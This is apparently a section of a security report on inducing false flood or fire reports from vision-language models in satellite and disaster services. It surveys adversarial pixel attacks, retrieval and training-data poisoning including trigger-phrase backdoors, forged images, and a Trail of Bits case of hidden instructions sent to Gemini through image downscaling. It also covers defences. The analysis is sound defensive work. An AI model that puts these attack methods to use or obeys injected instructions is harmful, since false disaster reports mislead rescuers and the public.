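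Changing which texts the system retrieves is much easier than making it retrieve particular ones. Blurring the pictures changed GeoRSCLIP's top five texts for 99.7% of them, but put a weather text in the top five for only 0.9%. The researchers propose, but did not test, a defence that retrieves texts for slightly altered copies of a picture and treats a large change in the results as a warning sign. If an ordinary blur changes the top five almost every time, this defence could also flag pictures that nobody has tampered with, though a milder blur might cause fewer false alarms.

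### From fetched texts to false answers

The researchers then gave six VLMs the 303 affected pictures, along with the texts retrieved for each. Qwen2.5-VL gave 172 answers that mentioned weather where its answer for the original picture had not. LLaVA-1.6 gave 121 such answers, InstructBLIP 107 and LLaVA-1.5 86.

Qwen2.5-VL gave new weather answers in 172 (57%) of the 303 cases where the first stage had already worked. Across all 700 pictures the attacker starts with, the rate is at least 172/700, or 24.6%. It could be higher, because the researchers did not run the VLMs on the other 397 pictures, and a model might detect the added clouds without any supporting text.

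That last possibility raises a serious objection, because the altered pictures contain clouds and a model that reports them may simply be describing the image. The clouds are visible enough that 21 of 30 people who looked at one altered picture thought its clouds or haze were artificial. A careful person would also report cloud in such a picture, so by the test given early in this report, the picture is a forgery that the model read correctly.

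The scoring doesn't separate the two explanations. The judge, a Gemma 4 model, read the question, the fetched texts and the two answers, but its instructions included neither picture. It counted weather as a hallucination if the texts and answer for the original picture did not support it. "Farmland with clouds above it" could therefore count as a hallucination even when the farmland did have clouds above it.

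Random clouds led to 12 new weather answers from LLaVA-1.5, 18 from LLaVA-1.6 and 44 from InstructBLIP, far fewer than CloudWeb did. So visible cloud alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though the random clouds may also have been harder to see. Testing the VLM on the cloudy picture with the original texts, and on the original picture with the weather texts, would show how much the cloud and the texts each contribute.

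Some of the paper's examples are harder to explain as accurate descriptions of the altered image. For a picture of green farmland with crossing roads, none of the six models mentioned a pond before the attack, but four did afterwards. Qwen2.5-VL described "an irregular blue pond surrounded by farmlands". The overlay adds cloud, not water, so the pond probably came from the fetched texts. The library includes descriptions such as "Several ponds are surrounded by clouds and green trees", and a system that fetches this text because it mentions clouds also gives the model the mention of ponds.

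In another example, the question was how the land had changed, and the right answer was that someone had built a road through the woods. After the attack, the remote-sensing model H2RSVLM answered that cloud cover had increased and the river had changed direction. GeoChat described a grass field as a waterfront with ships and harbours.

These examples are the closest in the study to a false flood report, because the models reported water where there was probably none. But the attacker didn't choose water as the output, and the researchers picked one example from each collection without counting how often this happened.

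### Aiming at floods or fires

Someone who wanted a false flood report would aim the attack at flood documents instead of weather ones. The researchers did not try this, but they compared three kinds of weather target. On GeoRSCLIP, texts about cloud reached the top five for 19.1% of pictures, texts about smoke or mist for 7.1%, and texts about fog or haze for 2.4%. With the larger OpenAI model, the figures were 37.4% for cloud and only 1.0% for smoke or mist. CloudWeb suits cloud texts best because its bright, soft patches look like clouds. This suggests CloudWeb would be a poor way to fake a fire, and that a flood attack would need a pattern that looks more like water.

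Results also varied with the pictures. Weather texts reached GeoRSCLIP's top five for 28% of FloodNet's post-hurricane photographs and 83% of the pictures in a collection of low-resolution satellite images. The researchers list among their failures a FloodNet picture paired with a question about whether the area is flooded. A search with the original picture returned a text about two cars in a river, while a search with the altered version returned one about sunlight on potholes full of water, and no weather text.

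A smaller library gave the attacker fewer texts to exploit. When the researchers cut it to 10,000 texts, CloudWeb's rate on GeoRSCLIP fell from 41.1% (in this run) to 19.4%. An operator who needs only flood records for one country could remove most of the irrelevant texts, but would have to keep the flood documents, which are the ones an attacker would want.

*Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings* (Walsh, Fawcett and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoQuery, a satellite image search system that helped Australia's National Emergency Management Agency find flood-prone areas as Cyclone Alfred approached Brisbane in March 2025. GeoQuery matches a user's typed request to descriptions of 100,000 satellite images, then searches for similar-looking images across the world. Gemini 1.5 wrote the descriptions, so one with an ordinary error would be stored in the library alongside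 the accurate ones.

CloudWeb would be hard to use against GeoQuery. The attacker would have to alter the archive, where each image is the median of a season's cloud-free pixels, and taking the median would remove clouds that appeared in only one picture. GeoQuery also looks for places that could flood, not floods in progress. Nobody seems to have tested an attack on it. A system that retrieves evidence for pictures sent in by the public would be more exposed.

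### Planted documents

An attacker who can add documents to the library can mislead the model without changing the picture. The planted document has to be similar enough to the question for the system to fetch it, and has to lead the model to the answer the attacker wants.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested planted texts on language models that answer written questions. Planting five texts for each question in a database of millions produced the attacker's chosen false answer 90% of the time. A large database offers little protection because the system gives the model only the few texts that best match the question, and five texts written for that question can fill all of those places.

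Attacks on VLMs may need even less planted material. *PoisonedEye* describes an attack on systems that retrieve both pictures and text, in which planting a single sample changed the model's answer to a chosen query. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) used a few pairs of pictures and texts. *One Pic Is All It Takes* shows that one planted image can be enough against systems that store screenshots of document pages instead of plain text. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues also steered models toward chosen answers by planting false pictures and text. None of these studies is about floods or satellite images.

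*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack in *PoisonedRAG* works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those the system fetches. If the system fetches ten texts about the height of a mountain, and seven give the right height, the three planted ones will usually fail.

A false report of a flood might need fewer planted documents than the false answers in these studies did, for two reasons. First, newspapers report that a town has flooded but rarely that it has not, so if someone asks whether the river town flooded yesterday, there may be no correct text to retrieve instead of a planted one. Second, a model may reject a planted text that contradicts its training, such as one that puts Paris in Spain, but nothing in its training contradicts a flood yesterday in a small town. An operator could reduce the attacker's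 advantage by storing routine river readings in the same library, so that every ordinary day has a document showing a normal water level.

A VLM given a picture of a dry town and a planted article about a flood there might rely on the picture over the article, but no published test seems to have tried this. The closest evidence is the surgical study, where false text about bleeding misled Qwen2.5-VL almost every time, so a clear picture is not much of a safeguard with some models.

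The attacker's main obstacle is getting the document into the library. This would be difficult if the library held only the operator's own past reports, but much easier if the software automatically collected news and social media posts, as a flood service might do to hear about floods early.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant false examples in the documents and pictures used to train a model, which is called data poisoning. The planted examples are a tiny share of the training data, but a few can be enough to change the model's behavior if they all show the same unusual pattern.

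The most relevant result for image encoders is a 2021 attack by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis on models trained the same way as CLIP. They could make such a model give one chosen picture a false label by controlling about three of its 3 million captioned training pictures (0.0001%). They needed to control about 300 (0.01%) to make it mislabel any picture with a small patch on it.

The attacker needs only three captioned pictures, but must know in advance which picture the model will later see. For the river town, they could caption old satellite images as showing a flood, but the next image will have different light, haze and crops. The patch version works on new pictures, but the attacker would have to get the patch into the picture, and it is difficult to print one large enough for a satellite to see.

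Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that 250 documents planted in training data were enough to make language models write nonsense when a prompt contained a hidden trigger phrase. The number stayed about the same for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. Reporting a flood in a particular town is more complex than writing nonsense, so a convincing false report may require more than 250 documents.

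An operator that downloads Gemma 3 also relies on whatever checks Google made on its training data. Any further training gives attackers another chance to insert altered data, this time into a much smaller dataset. Shadowcast, a 2024 attack on VLMs, needed as few as 50 altered samples in this further training to make a model confuse one thing with another. If an operator trained a flood detector on a few thousand images from public collections, 50 would be a noticeable share, but the altered images look normal, so someone checking them by eye would probably miss them.

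Poisoning training data takes more patience than planting a false document in a retrieval library. The attacker has to act before training, can't see whether the attack worked, and may wait months for the model to be deployed. Poisoning is also harder to undo, because an operator can delete a false document in a minute but may have to retrain the model to remove the effect of poisoned data.

### Forged satellite images

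An attacker can also forge a picture of the river town under water, which the VLM would then read correctly. Making such a picture used to take some skill, but on 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a real place and type what they wanted to see there. Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, reported for NPR that Google announced the tool's removal a day later. NPR had easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal in the Persian Gulf, though neither event had happened. The researcher Henk van Ess requested several images, including one of a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that "Nothing was refused."

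Google said that professionals had used the tool for useful purposes, but that people had also shared screenshots that seemed to violate its policies. It withdrew the tool while it worked on stronger guardrails. According to *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), the company also told Axios that the generated images carried an AI watermark and did not appear in the main version of Google Earth, so other users looking up the Capitol would not have seen it flooded. But a watermark only helps if the recipient checks for it, and asking a VLM to describe a flood does not tell it to check.

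Brumfiel describes fake images of a damaged US base in Bahrain that circulated in Iranian media early in the US-Israel war with Iran. The images appear to combine real Google Earth images with damage generated by Google's AI. Starting from a real image keeps the roads and roofs in the right places, which is difficult with precise pixel attacks.

If a model can't tell a generated flood from a real one, improving its detection of real floods also makes forgeries more likely to succeed. A forged picture would produce a false report 90% of the time with a model that detects 90% of real floods, and 99% of the time if detection improved to 99%. The forger doesn't need to know which model the operator uses, since the same picture would work on most of them. Nobody seems to have measured this for generated satellite images of floods.

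Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that satellite imagery has been "kind of a safe bet" for verifying events because it is hard to fake. Companies or institutions usually control the images, and outsiders have found them hard to imitate. Image generators have made imitation easy, but forgers still have no access to the satellite, and a picture that arrives through social media hasn't come from the satellite's operator. A flood service avoids most of this risk if it accepts images only from its own suppliers, but not if it also collects pictures from the public.

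### The bridge in Lancaster

A forged picture has already disrupted a public service. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in England. A picture that appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media. As 1News reported in *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was undamaged, but 32 passenger and freight services were delayed.

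Lord Hendy, a transport minister, confirmed the case in a written answer to Parliament on 22 December, which Parallel Parliament published as *Railways* (2025). He described the picture as AI-generated and wrote that Network Rail had treated it like any other unconfirmed report. Five days earlier, the law firm CMS had been more cautious in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), describing the picture as suspected to be AI-generated and its exact origin as still unverified.

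The picture was taken from the ground, or made to look that way. The accounts don't mention a VLM, and people decided to stop the trains. The case is therefore evidence about the effects a false report can have, not about whether a model would produce one.

Network Rail's decision makes sense even if its staff doubted the picture. Let p be the chance that the damage is real, L the loss if a train crosses a broken bridge, and c the cost of stopping trains for an inspection. Stopping is worthwhile when

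pL > c

If a derailment would cost 10,000 times as much as a ninety-minute stop, a one-in-10,000 chance of derailment is enough to justify stopping the trains. A forger therefore only has to make a broken bridge hard to rule out. The same reasoning applies to a forged flood report, but the evidence has to be better because evacuating a town costs much more than stopping some trains.

The earthquake probably helped too, because a picture of a collapsed bridge was plausible a few hours after a tremor, but might have looked like a joke on an ordinary day. A forged flood image would be most convincing during heavy rain, which is also when a flood service is busiest and has the least time to check.

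Network Rail settled the question by sending people to look at the bridge, which took ninety minutes for one structure in an English city. Checking a remote valley in person could take days, which is one reason to use a satellite instead.

### False news articles

Researchers now use language models to find floods in news reports. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes the largest example, a Google project that used Gemini to turn news articles from 2000 onward into 2.6 million records of floods in more than 150 countries. An older inventory maintained by the United Nations and the European Commission has about 10,000 entries. Floods are hard to count because there is no worldwide network of flood sensors like the seismometers that record earthquakes, and satellites miss many short floods because of cloud or because they pass over too late.

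The software collects articles in 80 languages that are mainly about flooding and translates them into English. Gemini then picks out the articles that describe an actual flood, works out the date from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and identifies the streets or districts affected. Other software finds these places on a map.

When people checked a sample, 60% of the records had both the right place and time. Another 22% were close enough to be useful, for example because they gave the right district or were within a day of the flood's peak, for a total of 82%. The sample was 400 records, according to *google groundsource explorer*, a website for browsing the data, so the margin of error on the 82% is about four percentage points. *Groundsource*, a conference abstract by Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026), gives different figures of about 800,000 events and 75% precision, presumably for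 an earlier version.

The remaining 18% would come to nearly half a million records. In *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods*, alphasignalai notes that some put a city in the wrong country or have a date that Gemini invented from a vague report. A record with the wrong town or day is a report of a flood that did not happen at that place and time. These ordinary errors far outnumber the false records an attacker is likely to add.

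Groundsource also filters its records. The part of Gemini's prompt that alphasignalai published defines an actual flood as "an event that the text describes as a fact". The prompt excludes warnings, forecasts, policy debates, and articles about separate floods in different places. Later filters drop any event that covers more than 5,000 square kilometres, is more than 500 kilometres across, or lasts more than a week.

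These filters are sensible for genuine articles, where the usual problem is a warning that looks like a report, but they would do little to stop a false article. An invented article that states as fact that a small flood hit a named town on a named day meets all their criteria. A genuine article with vague dates and several locations is more likely to fail. None of the filters in the published descriptions compares the article with rainfall, a river gauge or a satellite image. The false article would first have to get into the collection of news that Google uses, which may be the hardest step. No one seems to have published a test of whether it could.

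Even if it did, it would have little effect on Google's flood warnings. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) explains that Groundsource supplies the past floods from which the forecasting model learns. The model's live inputs are weather measurements and forecasts, along with fixed facts such as terrain and how built-up an area is. A false article therefore can't set off a warning directly. It could only enter a later round of training, as one record among millions.

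The model already seems to tolerate many bad records. Zlydenko and Cohen found that in many of the countries that flood most often, it is about as accurate as the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings are in the United States. But ordinary errors vary and partly cancel out, while an attacker's false records would all bias the model in the same direction. They would matter most in regions with little news, where a few false articles could make up much of the record. Google also uses Groundsource to measure how many of the model's warnings are correct, so a false record could make a false warning look correct.

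False articles would be more dangerous in a system that uses news to decide whether a particular flood took place. *Flood Event Extraction from News Media to Support Satellite-Based Flood Insurance* (2023) describes work toward such a system. The researchers collected 39,777 articles that matched searches for floods in Bangladesh, and two experts labelled 1,380 of them. Only 400 of those were about a real flood, so a keyword search alone would return mostly articles that were not. As in Groundsource, the label separates real floods from hypothetical ones but doesn't indicate whether the newspaper was right.

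But the insurance project took its articles from only ten news organisations, nine national ones in Bangladesh and the *New York Times*. An attacker would have to get a false story past the editors of one of them or break into its website, which is much harder than publishing a page on the open web. However, ten news organisations will miss many of the small floods that Groundsource was built to find.

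A false document can also spread beyond the place where someone planted it. In 2026, journalists reported on bixonimania, an eye condition that a researcher had made up and described in fake papers. Chatbots told people it was real, and some genuine research papers cited it. Someone who looked it up afterward would have found several sources that all traced back to the same invention.

A false flood report could spread in the same way. Other websites copy one article about the river town, a chatbot repeats it, and a system like Groundsource adds it to a database. The VLM's operator then checks a doubtful report against all of these sources and finds that they agree. The operator can't learn anything from that agreement without tracing each source back to a person or an instrument that observed the river.

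## What changes when the target is a running system

In most attack tests, the researchers gave an altered picture directly to the model and chose the question themselves. Someone who wants a running system to report a false flood needs a picture that still works after the operator's software has processed it. That software may cut the picture into tiles, shrink it, compress it, and ask the model about it in words the attacker has never seen. Some of these steps ruin an attack, some barely affect it, and a few make it easier.

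### Getting the input in

An outsider could change a picture on board a satellite like YAM-9 only by breaking into the satellite or into the software that engineers upload to it. Anyone with that access could write "flood" in the report directly, without changing the picture. Faint pixel changes therefore make sense mainly against ground systems that accept picture files from outsiders.

The path from camera to model may get longer. *StarMind* proposes that one satellite send its images over an optical link to a second for processing, and that a third deliver the result to the ground. Different companies might run the three satellites, and each handover is another place where someone could alter the picture. The proposal includes a signed record of each result's input, processing steps and model version, though existing satellite standards have no end-to-end equivalent. Such a record should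 show whether a picture was altered on the way, but not whether the model wrote a false report about an unaltered one.

An attacker needs much less access to use words or forged pictures, because anyone can phone in a rumour, publish an article or send pictures to a service that asks for them.

### Unknown prompts

An attack on the image encoder doesn't depend much on the prompt. For a given image, Gemma 3's encoder produces the same 256 visual tokens whatever the question is, so an attacker can make them resemble those of a flood image without knowing the question. The prompt still affects whether the answer mentions water. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which introduces a pixel attack called FRA-Attack, used only the prompt "Describe this image" and leaves specific questions and longer conversations to future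 work.

Not knowing the prompt is a bigger obstacle for an attack that aims at particular words, as the white-box tests on Qwen3-VL suggested.

### Tiles and resizing

Suppose the software cuts a large image into 64 tiles and shows them to the model one at a time. If an attacker spreads a false flood across the whole image, each tile contains only a small piece of it. But an attacker who knows where the cuts fall could fit the whole false flood into one tile, which may be enough to trigger an alarm.

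Slight misalignment doesn't seem to weaken the attack much. When researchers cropped FRA-Attack's pictures to the central nine tenths and enlarged the result, the attack succeeded 83% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 59% on GPT-5.4 and 63% on Gemini 3 Flash. Success meant that a judge scored the model's description at least halfway similar to that of the target picture. The average success rate was 68%, higher than the 60% without cropping, perhaps because the researchers had used random crops to prepare the attack.

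Tiling also gives ordinary errors more chances. With a false positive rate of 2% per tile and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a flood-free image is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

Mild resizing barely weakens the best attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports that an attack on GPT-5 still succeeded 96% of the time after resizing to 512 pixels and 94% after resizing to 768. These rates use the study's own scoring and come from only 50 pictures.

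Shrinking an image heavily should weaken the attack more. If the software averages 56 original pixels into one, changes that vary at random from pixel to pixel mostly cancel. The remaining change is smaller by a factor of √56, or about 7.5, so a change of 16/255 becomes roughly 2/255. FRA-Attack succeeded only 4% of the time even at 4/255. However, an attacker who knows the final size can use a coarser pattern that survives the averaging, and Gemma 3's input size is public.

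### Pictures that change when they shrink

Resizing can also create an attack. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a picture can look harmless at full size but reveal hidden text when software shrinks it. In several Google products built on Gemini, the company used this to send the model instructions that users couldn't see, because the model received the shrunken picture while users saw the original.

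The trick works because each pixel in the small picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the large one, and some common shrinking methods give a few of those pixels nearly all the weight. In the extreme case, the software uses only one pixel in 56. Someone who controlled those pixels, under 2% of the total, would control everything the model receives, while the rest of the large picture could still show a dry town.

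Trail of Bits hid text, but the same principle applies to any picture, including one of a flood. This forgery is unusual because a careful person would report a flood from the shrunken picture and a dry town from the original. An operator can easily defend against it by shrinking images with a method that averages all the pixels, and by showing analysts the exact picture the model received. Analysts can't see that picture if the satellite sends down only text.

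### Compression, blur and noise

CloudWeb, the attack that adds clouds to pictures so that a system retrieves weather texts, works almost as well after ordinary image processing. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* reports that a weather text reached the top five results for 41% to 43% of unprocessed pictures, depending on the run, and for 37% to 43% of pictures after JPEG compression, mild blur or resizing.

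The paper explains this with an approximation. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i, and gᵢ is how strongly that pixel affects the picture's similarity to a weather text, then

change in similarity ≈ Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ

A cloud pushes large groups of neighbouring pixels the same way, so its effects add up. Compression and blur remove fine detail but leave broad patches intact. But the cloud has to be visible. When the researchers made it more transparent, the rate fell to 8%. A service that masks or discards cloudy pictures before analysis might therefore stop the attack without trying to detect it.

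Small pixel changes are more fragile, but often not fragile enough. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tested its attack, IAU-FOA, and the older M-Attack-V2 on six commercial models. These are the average rates at which everyday photographs, after processing, led to a description resembling the target's:

| Processing before the model reads the picture | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
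|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits per channel) | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained purifier | 29.7% | 58.7% |

Smoothing reduces attack success more than compression does in these tests, and the difference is larger for FRA-Attack. Its average success on three commercial models was 61% after compression, about the same as without it, but a light blur cut the average to 18% and success on GPT-5.4 to 3%.

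Some other attacks mostly fail even against compression. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack meant to make models that operate computer screens click in a chosen wrong place. Compression or a mild blur cut its success rate to below 5%. *GapAttack* (2026) reports that, after compression, its attack produced the chosen caption at most 35% of the time, and 23% on average across its settings. By contrast, an attack on open models in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) still averaged 70% success after compression.

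Much of this spread probably comes from how the attackers prepared. *MissClick* did not prepare its attack for compression or blur, and warns that its results don't show how a prepared attack would do. The SAGA tests showed that attackers can prepare for both. Compression and blur also lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. One screen-reading model fell from 84% to 81% with blur and to 79% with compression, while another lost less than one point.

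Compression may not protect a model running in orbit, because the model can process the picture before the satellite compresses it for the radio link. Compression is more likely to matter for pictures that arrive through social media.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* comes closest to measuring the effect of sensor noise, with a test in which adding random noise cut the attack's success rate to 68% on both GPT-4o and GPT-5. A camera, however, adds its noise before anyone can edit the file, so sensor noise hinders printed patches and heat patterns, which the camera has to photograph, but not later edits.

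Corrections to brightness and colour may not help the defender much either. Preparing the IAU-FOA attack on copies of each picture with different brightness and white balance raised its success rate on unprocessed pictures from 67.5% to 85.5%. An attack prepared this way should also tolerate the corrections made to satellite images.

None of these tests of small pixel changes used satellite images. Fu and colleagues, who have the best results on overhead pictures, didn't report what happened after compression or resizing.

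### The model on board

Engineers often round a model's weights so that it fits on a small computer. The attacker may then have the full version of Gemma 3 while the satellite runs a rounded one. None of the studies above measured how much this matters. It seems unlikely to matter much, because pixel attacks often transfer between models with entirely different weights, and a rounded copy's weights are close to the original's. The attacker could also prepare the picture against several rounded copies. Rounding may also cause more errors when there is no attack, so an operator should measure the false positive rate on the version that runs on the satellite.

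The FRA-Attack study's laboratory scores for Gemma 3 are a poor guide to the risk in orbit, because they seem to reflect a quirk in how the model's descriptions are scored more than a special weakness. Under a loose scoring rule, four weak older attacks appeared to succeed 54% to 68% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only 1% to 11% of the time on the other open models. Under the strictest rule, one of these weak attacks did slightly better on Gemma than FRA-Attack itself (10% against 9.5%).

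### Repeated passes

A satellite may photograph the same town again the next day, or several satellites may do so within hours. These extra pictures can make an attack harder or easier, depending on how the operator combines the results. Suppose three consecutive pictures are altered, and each has an independent 50% chance of causing a false flood report. The attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time if the operator acts only when the model reports a flood in all three, but 87.5% of the time if one report is enough.

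Real attempts wouldn't be independent. Something on the ground stays there between passes, though the light and the camera's angle change. An attacker who alters files needs access to every new file, but can adapt the change to each one. The attacks on VLMs were mostly scored on single images, so there is little data for replacing the 50% with a better figure.

### How one false label leads to another

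On NAVI-Orbital, one agent classifies the image and another answers questions about the result. Suppose an attacker fools the first agent into writing "flooded residential area" about the dry town, and an operator asks how deep the water is. If the second agent works from that text, it can't detect the mistake, so the attacker doesn't have to fool it separately. Anything the second agent adds about depth or blocked roads will make the false report look better supported.

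Labels can also affect which pictures a satellite takes. In July 2025, NASA JPL tested Dynamic Targeting on the satellite CogniSAT-6. The satellite tilted forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographed the ground ahead. Software (not a VLM) marked the clouds and planned where to point the camera as the satellite passed overhead. This took 60 to 90 seconds, without human involvement. In this design, the satellite cancels the picture if the view ahead is cloudy, which saves storage.

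In such a system, a false "flood" label would probably lead to more pictures of the town, which could correct the mistake, whereas a false "cloudy" label removes the picture that would have shown it. Onboard filters that discard uninteresting images before transmission remove evidence in the same way. This kind of automation therefore makes missed events harder to discover than falsely reported ones.

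JPL also plans to have a leading satellite send its analysis to a trailing one, and perhaps to dozens. One false flood label could then turn many cameras toward a dry town and away from everything else. The new pictures would be a good check on the label if each satellite analyzed its own picture independently. A message such as "photograph the flooded town" would weaken that check, because it gives the next model a false premise, and small models tend to accept those. Sending only the coordinates and a neutral question would be safer.

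### A small model in orbit and a larger one on the ground

Satellite computers can run only small models, so some researchers add a larger model on the ground. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, SpaceVerse, in *A Satellite-Ground Synergistic Large Vision-Language Model System for Earth Observation*. They ran a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on an emulated satellite and a 7-billion-parameter version on the ground.

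The ground model can't check everything. A satellite in their calculations was in contact with a ground station for only 4.33% of its orbit, and when they sent raw images down, transmission took up 76% of the total time. SpaceVerse therefore uses a small extra network to decide which pictures need a second look:

1. The network reads the onboard encoder's output and estimates how similar the two models' answers would be.
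2. If the estimate is below a threshold, the satellite sends the picture down.
3. Otherwise the onboard model writes part of its answer, and the network estimates again with that text included.
4. If the estimate stays high to the end, the onboard answer is final.

This improved accuracy by an average of 31.2% over earlier systems and cut delays by about half. It should catch many ordinary errors, such as the small model misreading a shadow.

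The network is less well suited to induced false reports. It learned to predict when the two models would disagree, so it does not flag a mistake that both make. It also relies on the encoder output, which a pixel attack distorts. If the attack makes the dry town look like an obvious flood, the network may treat the picture as an easy case. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and an attacked picture might instead look strange enough to send down.

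Let r be the share of false reports that the satellite sends down for checking, and c the share of those that the ground model corrects. The share that survives is

1 − rc

If the satellite sent down 30% of its 200 ordinary false alarms and the ground model corrected 80% of those, 152 would remain. A better ground model would raise the correction rate, but it couldn't correct the 140 false alarms that were never sent down.

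Even an image that is sent to the ground may not arrive in full detail. SpaceVerse scores each region by how well its embeddings match the words of the prompt, then compresses the low-scoring regions to save bandwidth. If an attack makes a field match the word "flood", that field may arrive in full detail while the dry streets around it arrive blurred.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a similar system called Grace, which adds retrieval. The ground station keeps a large archive of satellite images with questions and expert answers, and the satellite carries a small selection from it. For each new picture, Grace looks up the most similar records. It accepts the onboard answer only if the archive has enough relevant material and the model's confidence is high. Otherwise, Grace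 holds the picture until the satellite's next contact with the ground station, which lasts about 5 minutes in a 95-minute orbit.

The archive test may help Grace detect a picture unlike anything on record. But it finds similar records by comparing embeddings, so a picture altered to resemble a flood could retrieve records of real floods, along with expert answers confirming that those floods happened. Because experts write the answers, planting a record is harder than in a system that collects web pages.

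In tests of ordinary questions about satellite images, the 2-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used was right 55.9% of the time and the larger one 68.0%, so the second check is more accurate but still far from reliable. Both systems also pair two models from the same family, which may share weaknesses. The GHOST tests showed that even unrelated models often share them.

It would be safer to send every flood alarm down with its picture, whatever the confidence. Figures from Li and colleagues suggest this is feasible if alarms are rare. The WorldView-3 satellite can photograph about 470 large scenes a day, each about 40 gigabits after compression. At top speed, it can send down nine of them in a five-minute contact, or about 140 a day with one contact per orbit. That is too few to cover every scene but enough for a few alarms, and a crop of the supposed flood would take far less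 data. The analyst would still have to wait for the next contact.

### Who could supply each input

The table lists the access and knowledge that each kind of input requires. The success rates are defined differently and often come from other fields, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Input | Who could supply it | Knowledge needed | Best measured success | Tried on a running scientific system? |
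|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes, prepared on other models | Anyone whose picture files the system accepts | Public encoders | 88% of overhead pictures described as another type of land cover (Fu and colleagues) | No |
| Small pixel changes, prepared on the model itself | The same | The model's weights | About 90% of attempts produced a chosen text (VMA) | No |
| Pixel changes that add one object | The same | The model's image encoder | 70% of everyday photographs (ADVEDM) | No |
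| Redrawn picture that hints at an object | The same | Weights of the model or a similar one | 32% of everyday photographs (GHOST) | No |
| Added clouds | The same | A public retriever | 43% of overhead pictures brought up a weather text (*From Clouds to Hallucinations*) | No |
| Picture that changes when it shrinks | The same | The resizing method | Shown to work with hidden text, no rate | No, but it worked on commercial products |
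| False text in the picture | The same | None | Wrong answers on 97% of surgical clips without bleeding (Qwen2.5-VL) | No |
| Forged picture | The same | None | No rate for VLMs | No, but a picture of a broken bridge led staff to stop trains |
| Printed patch | Anyone who can reach the camera's view | Public encoders | False stop sign in 40% of street scenes, with patches added digitally (PhysPatch) | No |
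| Heat pattern | Someone who can warm or cool the scene | An encoder for infrared images | 48.5% of scene labels changed, with the pattern added digitally (AirflowAttack) | No |
| False measurements | Someone who controls an instrument | The weather model's weights | Forecasts of extreme weather from less than 0.1% extra noise, on average | No, only on GenCast offline |
| Question that presumes the event | An operator, or anyone who can prompt one to ask | None | 98% of false premises about similar objects accepted (smallest Gemma 3) | No |
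| Planted document | Anyone who can publish where the system collects | The likely question | 90% of written questions (PoisonedRAG) | No |
| Altered training data | Anyone who can add to the training collection | What the model will see later | A chosen picture mislabelled with about three false captions in 3 million | No |

False text, forged pictures and questions that presume a hazard require no technical knowledge, and they depend least on how the operator resizes or compresses images. Someone with limited skill would have little reason to start with pixel-level attacks.

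None of the studies behind these rates, covered in the last column, attacked an operating flood or fire service. That is weak evidence that such services are safe, because researchers would need the operator's permission and a successful test could send rescuers to the wrong town. An operator that discovered an attack might also not disclose it. The closest evidence is from commercial products, where *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports a 92% success rate, again by its own scoring. Those products accept pictures from anyone, so the result may not apply to a service that takes its images only from a satellite.

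## Telling an induced report from an ordinary error

Someone may already have attacked a flood service without the operator noticing. In the earlier example of 10,000 scenes, the model raises about 200 false alarms by chance, and an induced one would look like any other. The operator first has to find out whether the town is flooded and then, if it isn't, what caused the false report. Most of the available tests help with only one of these questions.

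A suspected case of tampering in Paris shows what evidence of an induced report can look like, though it involves a thermometer and not a VLM. On 15 April 2026, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded an unusual jump in temperature. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, had staked $119 on Paris passing the equivalent of 64°F that day and made a profit of $21,398. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike, and that the bet was 20 times larger than the trader's typical one. Users of online forums suggested that a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer had caused the spike. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint about possible tampering, and the police were still investigating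 when NPR published the story.

### How the two differ

| | Ordinary error | Induced false report |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A shadow, a wet field, a careless question or a missing file | An image, text, document or reading that someone made or altered |
| Content | Whatever the scene happens to resemble | What the attacker wants, as far as the method allows |
| Time and place | Wherever confusing conditions occur | Where and when a false report is useful |
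| Repeatability | Comes back with the same conditions | Comes back when the attacker tries again |
| Who gains | Nobody, or someone by luck | Usually the attacker |

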